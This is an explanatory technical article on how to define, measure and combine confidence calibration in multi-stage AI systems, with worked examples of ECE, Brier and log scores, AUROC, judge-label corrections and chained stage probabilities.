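# Calibration of confidence in composed AI systems

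## What calibration means when several components produce one answer

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a forecaster reports and how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on 70% of the days when it forecast a 70% chance. Statisticians developed the idea for weather forecasts and similar predictions in the second half of the twentieth century. Machine learning researchers now apply it to language models, which will give a probability for almost any answer on request.

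Most of this research concerns a single model that answers a single question. Many AI products are composed systems, in which the answer depends on several model calls, tools or checks. The user sees only the final answer, perhaps with one number beside it. That number is the system confidence, the probability the whole system reports that its final output is correct. People use it to decide whether to act on an answer or look the matter up themselves, and software uses it to decide whether an agent should continue, ask or stop. Both uses require knowing what the number is a probability of, and in a composed system there are several candidates.

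### A retriever, a reader and a checker

An investment firm might use a system to answer questions about its documents. An employee asks how much of a certain fund may be invested in one company's shares. A retriever searches the documents and returns a few passages. A reader, which is a language model, uses those passages to write the answer "10%". A checker, which is another model call, compares the answer with the passages and accepts or rejects it. Each component is a stage, and its output feeds the next one.

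Now suppose the fund changed its rules last year and the retriever returned the old version. The reader copies the limit correctly from the outdated document, and the checker accepts the answer because the passage contains the same limit. Both components worked as intended, but the employee receives a wrong answer.

### Which event the confidence refers to

Write Y = 1 if an output is correct and Y = 0 if it is not, and write c for the confidence that comes with it. Calibration then requires

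Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value p that the system reports. This is the form in which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, state it, following the statistician Philip Dawid's work of 1982. If the left-hand side is lower than p, the system is overconfident at p; if it is higher, the system is underconfident. The definition applies to a population of outputs. A single answer is right or wrong, and nobody can call it calibrated.

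The equation does not define "correct", and this is where a composed system differs from a single model. Suppose that, of 100 questions like the employee's, the retriever returns the current rules for 80 and outdated rules for 20. The reader copies the limit correctly 95% of the time, whichever version it receives, and always reports 95% confidence. That confidence is perfectly calibrated as the probability that the answer matches the passage. But if the outdated rules always give a different limit, the answer is right only 76% of the time (0.80 × 0.95), so 95% is overconfident by 19 points as the probability that the answer is right. The system introduced the error when it showed the reader's confidence to the employee as the probability of a right answer.

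The final answer can be right even when a stage fails. If the old and new rules give the same limit in 10 of the 20 outdated cases, the answer is right about 86 times in 100, more often than the retriever found the right document. Lin and colleagues therefore use separate variables for the success of each step and the success of the task, and they define task success by the task itself. The task variable equals the product of the step variables only when no later step can repair an earlier failure. An agent that repeats a failed search or revises its plan does not meet this condition.

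Final answers are often easier to label than the work of each stage, but a wrong final answer does not show which stage failed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions from financial documents, lists the possible causes. The agent may never find the evidence, or may find it without the relevant passage reaching the model's usable context. It may misread what it has, or break the required answer format. The grader may also reject a valid answer, which matters especially for calibration because, in practice, the grader's verdict is used as Y.

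### Calibration and discrimination

If the document system is right on 76% of questions, it can achieve perfect calibration by reporting 76% confidence in every answer. But these identical scores don't help an employee who can check only ten answers by hand choose which ten to check. They lack discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, whatever its scale.

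A recent study of mathematics found the reverse case, some discrimination with very poor calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of proving or disproving. It then forecast its success on each. The system worked on the conjectures for about three weeks, using literature search, computation and separate model instances that reviewed claimed proofs, so the forecasts were about a composed system. An audit left 87 valid problems. The average forecast was 61.7%, and the system solved nine, or 10.3%.

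Still, the forecasts ranked the problems better than chance. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The system solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the highest forecasts, even though the percentages themselves were far too high. However, there were only nine successes, and the model picked the problems itself, keeping only those it rated at 50% or above. Selecting problems this way tends to favor forecasts that are too high, so the gap between forecasts and results would probably be smaller on problems that somebody else had chosen.

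### Where a confidence number comes from

Designers of composed systems have several ways of producing a confidence number, and each one estimates something different.

| Source | How the system gets it | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | The prompt asks the model for a number with its answer | The event that the prompt names, by the model's own report |
| Token probabilities | The software multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens (pieces of words) | How likely the model is to write this exact text after this input |
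| Agreement among samples | The system runs the same question several times and counts matching answers | How consistently the system produces this answer |
| Verifier's score | A separate component grades the output | How well the output meets the verifier's own criterion |
| Trained predictor | A statistical model, fitted to past cases with known outcomes, reads features of the run | The chance of whatever outcome the past cases record, for similar cases |

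Token probabilities have a precise meaning. A language model assigns a text y, given an input x, the probability

p(y | x) = ∏ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

the product of the probabilities of each token given everything before it. For the reader, x includes the passages. If a passage contains the words "no more than 10%", the model will write "10%" with a probability close to one, and it makes no difference whether the rules are still in force. The measure also splits one meaning among several wordings: "Paris" and "It's Paris" share between them the probability that belongs to a single answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran into a further difficulty. Once a model has reasoned its way in writing to "the answer should be C", the probability of the token "C" on the next line mostly reflects that sentence.

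A stated percentage avoids these problems, because a prompt can request a probability for any event, including the correctness of the final answer. Its weakness is that the number is generated text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that it shifts with the wording of the prompt and that it mixes what the model represents internally with how well the model puts that into words. It is also coarse. On one test in the study by Michael and colleagues, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of five 91% of the time. Still, for the three models where the researchers could compare the signals, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in most cases.

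Agreement among samples can mislead in the document system. If the retriever returns the outdated rules every time, all ten runs will agree on the wrong limit. The checker's score misses this error too, because it measures whether the passages support the answer, and a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance even of that. A trained predictor can directly estimate whether the final answer is correct, because its designer chooses the labels. It could learn, for instance, that answers drawn from older documents are wrong more often. However, someone has to label the answers to past questions first, and the predictor's estimates hold only as long as new questions resemble those.

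### Recalibration

Recalibration can correct a confidence number that has the wrong scale. It involves collecting labelled cases, comparing stated confidence with observed accuracy, and fitting a map from confidence to accuracy, for which there are three standard choices.

- Platt scaling passes the score through an S-shaped logistic curve with two fitted numbers, a slope and an intercept.
- Temperature scaling divides the raw scores behind the probabilities (the logits) by one fitted number, and a number above one makes every probability less extreme.
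- Isotonic regression fits the step function that comes closest to the observed outcomes while never decreasing as confidence rises.

The conjecture forecasts show that the choice of method can matter a good deal. For a yes-or-no forecast, temperature scaling can move a probability towards 50% but never past it. Every forecast in that study was 50% or higher, so no temperature could have brought the average down to 10%. Platt scaling could have, because its intercept shifts the whole curve. Isotonic regression fits a map that can't decrease. The system solved three of the eight problems with forecasts in the eighties and failed on the only one at 90%, so isotonic regression would merge the two groups and assign all nine problems a probability of one third. With so few cases, that figure is a rough guess.

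If the Platt slope is positive, none of these maps reverses the order of two cases. They correct calibration but do little for discrimination. For example, a forecaster that gives every case the same confidence will still do so after recalibration. The labels used to fit the map determine which event the recalibrated confidence predicts, so a map fitted to the checker's verdicts will make the reader's confidence a good forecast of those verdicts.

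### How well single models are calibrated now

The component models are already miscalibrated before they are combined. Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Averaged over all sets, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

That average hides the hard-easy effect, which psychologists also see in people: overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. To isolate it, the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and asks the model to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. United States life tables supply the actual probability for any guess. The models' stated confidence rose as the margin widened, but by less than the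 actual probability did. With a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% on average, and the actual figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual figure was 92.0%.

The training data for some of the models evidently included the life tables; an automated judge found strong signs of this in 22% of responses. The effect persisted when the researchers kept only the responses without such signs. Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval. Their average gap between confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error) was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. They were less reliable on some other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 was overconfident on logic questions from the American law school admission test, with 71% stated confidence and 45% accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on reading questions, with 76%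 stated confidence and 98% accuracy.

The hard-easy effect is a problem for composed systems because the early stages determine how difficult the later stages' tasks are. A reader model given the wrong passages faces a much harder question than one given the right passages, and the LifeEval results suggest that its confidence will not fall enough to reflect this.

Newer models' Brier scores vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It gave each model a Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 did worse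 than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% each time. The Brier score also rewards discrimination, so it doesn't rank models by calibration alone. Despite its low score, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question.

Calibration errors are still large on very hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, chosen partly because earlier models got them wrong. At its launch, models got fewer than 10% right, with calibration errors above 80 points. In August 2025, the top entry on the leaderboard of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* had 25.3% accuracy and an error of 50. On the more recent leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose latest note is from September 2026, the top entry has 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39. Rising accuracy could explain the whole improvement in calibration error, because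 a model that stated 94% confidence for every question would also have an error of 39 at that accuracy. But accuracy alone does not determine the error, since two entries with about 46.5% accuracy have errors of 20 and 51.

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included some. The information developers do publish tends to be descriptive. For example, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

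The evidence closest to the document system comes from Sánchez, who gave 41 questions, three times each, to models working as agents in a synthetic archive of financial documents. With only the relevant documents in the archive, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but only 83% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave most of its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Those answers had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. When the rest of the archive was added as noise, the accuracy of Fable 5's answers at 90% or more fell to 88.9%, while their average confidence fell by only one point. These gaps between confidence and accuracy may be somewhat too large, because Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had marked correct answers wrong when they used an unlisted date format or abbreviation.

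## The measures of calibration and their errors

A measure of calibration needs a confidence c and a correctness label Y for each answer. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes 82 such measures. Evaluations of language models mostly use a handful of them, and even these can rank two systems differently.

A small example shows how they differ. Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The system is overconfident at 0.9 and calibrated at 0.6. Its base rate, the share it gets right overall, is 69%.

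### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, n is the total, and accₖ and confₖ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the example, ECE is 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09, so the stated confidence is off by nine percentage points on average. Because the absolute value removes the direction of the error, a report should also give the signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy. Here it is 0.78 − 0.69 = +0.09, and the plus sign indicates overconfidence.

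ECE does not measure discrimination. Wu and Gales (2021) point out in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that reporting the base rate for every input always yields perfect calibration. If the base rate were 0.69, a constant prediction of 0.69 would have an ECE of zero. For this reason, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn in *Know What You Don't Know* that measures built on bins can unfairly favor a predictor that has collapsed to a single value.

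### The Brier score

In the same notation, the Brier score is

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − Yᵢ)²

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The 100 answers have a Brier score of 0.222.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its true probability. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, reporting 0.75 gives an expected score of 0.1875, and reporting 0.9 gives a worse score of 0.21. The mean absolute difference between confidence and outcome lacks this property, because the forecaster would get its best expected score on the same answer by reporting 1.

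The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three terms:

Brier = a(1 − a) − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − a)² + Σₖ (nₖ/n)(cₖ − aₖ)²

Here a is the overall accuracy, and aₖ is the accuracy of the answers with confidence cₖ. The base-rate term, a(1 − a), depends only on how often the system is right. Resolution, which lowers the score, measures how far each aₖ lies from a. Reliability measures miscalibration and is zero for a calibrated system. In the example, the base-rate term minus resolution plus reliability gives a score of 0.2139 − 0.0054 + 0.0135 = 0.2220.

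A constant confidence of 0.69 has no resolution and no miscalibration, so its Brier score is 0.2139, which is lower (better) than the system's. The system's confidence carries some information about which answers are right, but its overconfidence at 0.9 raises the score by more than that information lowers it. Lowering 0.9 to 0.75 would remove the reliability term and keep the resolution, for a score of 0.2085.

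The split is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence. As Lane notes, it becomes uninformative when every answer has a slightly different confidence, because each answer then forms its own group and the reliability term equals the whole score. Stated percentages mostly avoid this problem, since language models tend to give multiples of five.

Even a perfectly calibrated system rarely has a Brier score of zero, and the base-rate term makes scores from different benchmarks hard to compare. A constant, calibrated forecast scores 0.2139 on a benchmark with 69% accuracy and 0.0475 on one with 95%. Lane recommends reporting the square root of the Brier score when samples are small, because it is stable and sets an upper limit on the calibration error. But the limit can be very loose. In the example it is 0.47, while the root-mean-square calibration gap is 0.12.

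### The log score

The log score is also proper, but it treats extreme confidence much more harshly:

Log score = −(1/n) Σᵢ [Yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − Yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

As with the Brier score, a lower log score is better. The example scores 0.662, and the constant 0.69 scores 0.619. A wrong answer adds 2.3 to the sum at a confidence of 0.9, 6.9 at 0.999, and an infinite amount at 1. This steep penalty is useful where a confident error would be very harmful, because the Brier score is almost the same for a wrong answer at 0.99 as at 0.999. But it also makes the log score sensitive to labelling mistakes. If a grader marks one correct answer with a confidence of 0.999 as wrong, the average over 100 answers rises by about 0.07, which is more than the difference between the system and the constant forecast. The same mistake adds at most 0.01 to the Brier score.

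### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. The 71% figure for the conjecture forecasts was an AUROC. If c₊ is the confidence of a random right answer and c₋ that of a random wrong one, and ties count as half, then

AUROC = Pr(c₊ > c₋) + ½ Pr(c₊ = c₋)

The example has 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs and ties in 1,059, so AUROC is 0.584. The constant forecast gets 0.5. Changing 0.9 to 0.75 or 0.99 would leave AUROC at 0.584 because the answers would stay in the same order.

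A high AUROC may also reflect the length of a run rather than self-knowledge. If long agent runs fail more often and confidence tends to drop as a run gets longer, confidence will separate successes from failures even if it adds no information beyond the step count. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing confidence with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far.

The risk-coverage curve shows what a user gains by acting only on confident answers. For each confidence threshold, it plots the share of questions that the system answers (coverage) against the error rate among those answers (risk). In the example, accepting every answer gives a risk of 31%, and accepting only those with a confidence of 0.9 gives a risk of 25% at 60% coverage. The area under the curve, which summarizes all thresholds, is 0.26 for the system, 0.31 for the constant forecast and 0.05 for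 a perfect ranking. Like AUROC, the curve does not depend on the scale of the confidence. It also does not measure the harm of not answering, which can be serious for an agent that stops with its work half done.

| Measure | System (0.9 and 0.6) | Constant (0.69) | Recalibrated (0.75 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.222 | 0.214 | 0.209 |
| Log score | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.607 |
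| AUROC | 0.584 | 0.5 | 0.584 |
| Risk at 60% coverage | 25% | 31% | 25% |

Different measures can also favor different methods in real evaluations. In an experiment with 300 runs of a question-answering agent, Lin and colleagues compared the agent's recalibrated forecasts of success with the running product of its confidence in each step. The recalibrated forecasts had a much lower ECE (0.028 against 0.084), but the product had a slightly better Brier score (0.226 against 0.229) and a higher AUROC (0.630 against 0.588).

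### Calibration as a standard result

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that researchers should report calibration for every model, instead of leaving it to specialists. They reason that developers improve what they measure, and that training for instruction following and human approval can make calibration worse even as accuracy rises. They propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, that leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat its absence like a missing description of the training settings. They think this could start immediately for multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code, where benchmarks already mark answers right or wrong. For open-ended writing, researchers still have to work out what the confidence should refer to and what counts as correct.

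The proposal would take little effort and would fill a gap. However, developers could easily game a leaderboard column that contained only ECE by using a constant forecast. Reporting the Brier score and AUROC next to it would expose this. The column would also need the number of questions and the binning rule, because ECE depends on both.

### Why a calibrated system has an ECE above zero

Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated and a bin contains ten answers with a confidence of 0.7. The expected number of right answers is seven, but the actual number will often be five, six, eight or nine. ECE counts each of these deviations as a positive gap, so they can't cancel out. For a calibrated bin with nₖ answers at confidence p, the average gap is approximately

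√(2p(1 − p) / (πnₖ)).

With ten answers at 0.7, this comes to about 0.12 (an exact calculation gives 0.11). With 100 answers per bin it is still 0.04.

This is a serious problem for agent benchmarks, which may have only about 100 tasks. Ten evenly filled bins hold ten tasks each, and a perfectly calibrated system with confidences near 0.7 will typically show an ECE of more than 0.1, which is larger than the 0.09 in the worked example, where the miscalibration is real. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, confirmed the effect by simulating a million samples of 200 cases each from a perfectly calibrated classifier. With the usual 15 bins, the measured error was consistently well above zero. They also found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least trustworthy when a system is well calibrated.

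A simulation can show how much of an observed ECE could be due to chance. The evaluator keeps the system's actual confidences, draws a random outcome for each answer with the stated probability of success, and computes ECE with the same bins. Repeating this several thousand times gives the range of ECE to expect from a calibrated system. For the confidences in the worked example, the simulated ECE averages about 0.04, so chance alone would produce roughly half of the observed 0.09. The overconfidence at 0.9 is still clear, because 45 right answers out of 60 is almost four standard deviations below the expected 54.

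Lin and colleagues used this kind of check on their agent runs. For the agent's stated confidence, the ECE at the worst step was 2.3 times the ECE for all steps together. Simulated agents that were calibrated at every step produced a ratio at least that large 45% of the time, so the ratio is not good evidence that calibration changed during the run.

### Choosing the bins

Using fewer bins reduces this noise but can hide real errors. Suppose 33 of the 40 answers that the system in the example gave with 0.6 confidence had been right, instead of 24. It would then be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, with an ECE of 0.18. With all 100 answers in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 78%, and ECE would be zero.

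In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. An image classifier they had recalibrated seemed to have an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that. They measured this on 25,000 test images, far more examples than most evaluations of composed systems have.

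Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins holding equal numbers of cases give less biased results than bins of equal width. Their method, ECE-sweep, uses as many equal-count bins as possible without accuracy falling from one bin to the next. The choice of measure can change which recalibration method looks best. For ten image classifiers, they used each measure to pick a recalibration method and compared the pick with the best one according to a more careful estimate. The two matched for three classifiers with standard ECE and for seven with ECE-sweep.

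ECE-sweep assumes that a system's accuracy never falls as its confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption for classifiers trained to maximize the probability of the correct label. Their argument doesn't automatically extend to a percentage that a language model writes, or to the share of samples that agree. When a system reports only a few distinct values, as in the worked example, the simplest choice is to give each value its own bin.

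### Removing the bias

For squared gaps, statisticians can estimate the contribution of chance and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues analyze an estimator from weather forecasting that does this:

Σₖ (nₖ/n) × [(cₖ − aₖ)² − aₖ(1 − aₖ)/(nₖ − 1)]

Without the subtracted part, this is the reliability term of the Brier score. In the example, the correction lowers it from 0.0135 to 0.0091. The result can be negative, which means the observed gaps are smaller than chance alone would usually produce. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of cases needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of bins with the correction.

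The absolute gaps in ECE have no equally simple correction. Kumar and colleagues propose simulating random variation in each bin's accuracy, measuring how much it inflates ECE, and subtracting that amount. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with a direct integral, which is faster. Neither correction recovers errors that cancel within a bin. In tests by Roelofs and colleagues, the debiased estimator worked better for perfectly calibrated models and ECE-sweep for miscalibrated ones. Since evaluators don't know in advance which kind they have, reporting both makes sense.

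### Runs that share tasks

Evaluators often run an agent several times on each task. This gives more data, but less than the number of runs suggests, because a hard task tends to defeat the agent every time. Sánchez's audit, for example, asked 41 questions three times each, for 123 answers. If m runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ in their outcomes, N runs carry about as much information as

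N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 123 answers are worth about 62, and if all three runs always had the same outcome, they would be worth 41.

The bootstrap, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval, can take this into account. It draws many new samples from the original data, at random and with replacement, and records how much the measure varies across them. When runs share tasks, each task should be drawn with all its runs. Several confidence reports from one agent run should also be drawn together, because they share one final outcome. If the confidences come from a recalibration map, the map should be refitted to each new sample. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, refitting roughly doubled the width of the intervals for fitted forecasts. Bootstrap intervals show only random variation, so if an ECE is biased upward, its interval will also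 be too high.

### Labels from an imperfect judge

So far, the labels have been correct. In many evaluations, though, another language model grades the answers, and it makes mistakes. Two numbers describe such a judge: sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a group of answers has a true accuracy of a, the judge will pass a share of

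observed = a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose the judge passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.8. A bin that is truly 90% right then appears to be 83% right (0.81 + 0.02), and a bin that is truly 30% right appears to be 41% right. A perfectly calibrated system would therefore look overconfident on its best answers and underconfident on its worst. At a true accuracy of 67%, this judge fails as many right answers as it passes wrong ones, so a system near that accuracy could have an almost correct overall score and still have a badly distorted calibration curve.

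Solving the equation for a gives a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the top bin, the formula gives (0.83 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.9. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to language model judges and add a confidence interval. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test answers and 200 human-labelled ones. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The formula corrects the accuracy of a group but does not identify which verdicts were wrong. That is enough for a calibration test, because the confidence and corrected accuracy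 of each group determine both ECE and the Brier score.

The correction works under three conditions. Sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than one, so the judge does better than chance. People must have labelled enough answers to measure both rates. Both rates must be the same for the answers under test as for the labelled ones. The share of right answers may differ between the two sets, which is the formula's main advantage over other corrections.

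In a calibration test, the judge's error rates must also be the same at every confidence level, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Suppose the judge tends to accept assertive writing and passes half of the wrong answers in the 0.9 group, instead of 20%. That group's true accuracy of 75% would appear as 80%, and the standard correction would raise it to 86%, hiding most of the overconfidence. Checking a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand at each confidence level would reveal the problem.

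The correction also makes the result less precise, because it divides every error by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J). Suppose people have labelled 100 right and 100 wrong answers to measure the judge's error rates. The variance formula of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% interval from 57% to 93% for the accuracy of the 0.9 group. With human labels for the same 60 answers, the interval would be 64% to 86%. Only the narrower interval excludes 90%, so only the human labels would show that the system is overconfident.

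### Comparing systems with the same judge

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for several systems can badly distort a comparison between those systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but it was 12.7 points behind in the raw verdicts and 33 points behind after the correction with shared error rates, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's, and sharing the error rates magnified the resulting error.

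Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ did better. This method starts with the model's accuracy on a human-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts differ between that sample and the full test set. When the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the human labels determine the result. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true difference. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically equal and the judge's J didn't clearly differ between them, the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

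Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model with a confidence interval, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. The same caution applies when comparing two versions of a composed system. A new verifier that changes the style of the final answers may also change the judge's error rates, so calibration could seem to improve or worsen when only the grading has changed.

Using a judge may not save human work. Lee and colleagues calculated when a fixed number of human labels is better used to measure a judge than to grade test answers directly. By their formula, even with unlimited verdicts, the judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of at least about 85% if the two are equal, and more when the true accuracy is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough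 on an easier benchmark. For an agent benchmark with 100 tasks, labelling 200 answers to measure the judge would take more human grading than labelling every final output once.

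## Combining the confidence of successive stages

For the document system, multiplying the retriever's success rate of 80% by the reader's 95% gave the correct rate for the whole system, 76%, because the reader was equally accurate with current and outdated documents. Suppose instead that outdated documents are harder to read, so the reader copies correctly from 98% of current documents and 83% of outdated ones. The reader's average rate is still 95% (0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.83), but both stages now succeed on 78.4% of questions (0.80 × 0.98), so multiplying 80% by 95% gives a result that is too low, 76%.

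Software that reports one confidence for a chain of steps often multiplies the confidences of the individual steps. An error of two percentage points may not matter much, but the error can be far larger when the chain has more steps or the steps depend more strongly on each other.

### Calibrated stages with a miscalibrated product

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem using two stages that depend on the same fair coin flip. Both stages succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each reports 50% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%, but the chain succeeds 50% of the time. If the second stage instead succeeds only on tails, each stage is still calibrated at 50% and the product is still 25%, but the chain never succeeds. Because the reported confidences are the same in both cases, no formula that uses only those confidences can be right in both.

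For two stages, the missing information is a single number, the correlation ρ between their successes. If the stages succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two stages are each correct with probability 0.9 and their failures have a correlation of 0.3, the probability that both are correct is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.837. Depending on the correlation, this probability can range from 0.8, when the failures never coincide, to 0.9, when they always do.

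Longer chains have similar limits. The chain's success rate is at least one minus the sum of the stages' failure rates (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the success rate of the weakest stage.

| Chain | Failures never coincide | Independent failures | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stages at 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 stages at 90% | 70% | 72.9% | 90% |
| 5 stages at 95% | 75% | 77.4% | 95% |
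| 20 stages at 95% | 0% | 35.8% | 95% |

In a short chain of reliable stages, the product of the stages' true success rates is close to the lowest chance of success that those rates allow. Multiplying the rates therefore gives a cautious estimate, because dependence between stages can raise the chance of success a good deal but can hardly lower it. In a chain of 20 stages, dependence can move the chance of success well above or well below this product.

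With three or more stages, knowing the correlation between every pair is no longer enough to calculate the probability that all of them succeed. Suppose two stages each succeed independently half the time, and a third succeeds if exactly one of them does and fails otherwise. Every pair is uncorrelated, yet the three stages never all succeed.

### The exact product and the error of the simple one

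A product can be exact if it uses the right probabilities. Let qₖ be the probability that stage k succeeds given that every earlier stage has succeeded. By the chain rule of probability, the chance R that all T stages succeed is

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T,

whatever the dependence between them. In the document system, this is the 0.80 × 0.98 calculation. To measure the 98%, the system's developers would test the reader on the questions for which the retriever found the right document. Giving the reader a hand-picked correct document for every question is a common shortcut, but it includes questions that defeated the retriever, and these may be harder for the reader as well.

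Conditional probabilities are hard to measure late in a long chain because few runs get that far without an error. If each step has a 95% chance of success when all earlier steps have succeeded, only about 180 of 500 runs will complete 20 steps without a failure.

Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from multiplying the overall success rates p₁, …, p_T instead:

|R − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ Σₖ |qₖ − pₖ|, summed from the second stage on, where

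qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁).

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that all stages before k succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and success at stage k. For two stages at 0.9 with a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 0.03 and the actual error is 0.027. A developer with labelled runs could use the limit to decide whether the simple product is good enough for a short chain.

The limit is less useful for long chains because its last factor grows as the earlier stages become less likely to all succeed. The factor is one third when they all succeed together 90% of the time, and two when they do so 20% of the time. Two probabilities can never differ by more than one, so the limit rules nothing out once it exceeds one. For 20 steps with a success rate of 90% each, this happens at a correlation of only about 0.13.

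### Average success rates and reported confidences

The limit applies to the product of average success rates, which is one fixed number for the whole system. In use, a system multiplies the confidences its stages output for each case, and these vary. Calibration ensures only that a stage's average confidence equals its average success rate.

Multiplying the stages' confidences can give the correct joint confidence when each confidence varies with the difficulty of the question. Suppose half the questions are easy and each stage succeeds on 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each stage succeeds on 50%. Among questions of the same difficulty, the stages fail independently. Each stage succeeds 70% of the time overall, so the product of the overall success rates is 0.49, but the true rate of joint success is 0.53, the average of 0.81 and 0.25. If both stages report 0.9 on easy questions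 and 0.5 on hard ones, the product of their confidences is exactly right for each group, because the confidences already account for the dependence caused by shared difficulty.

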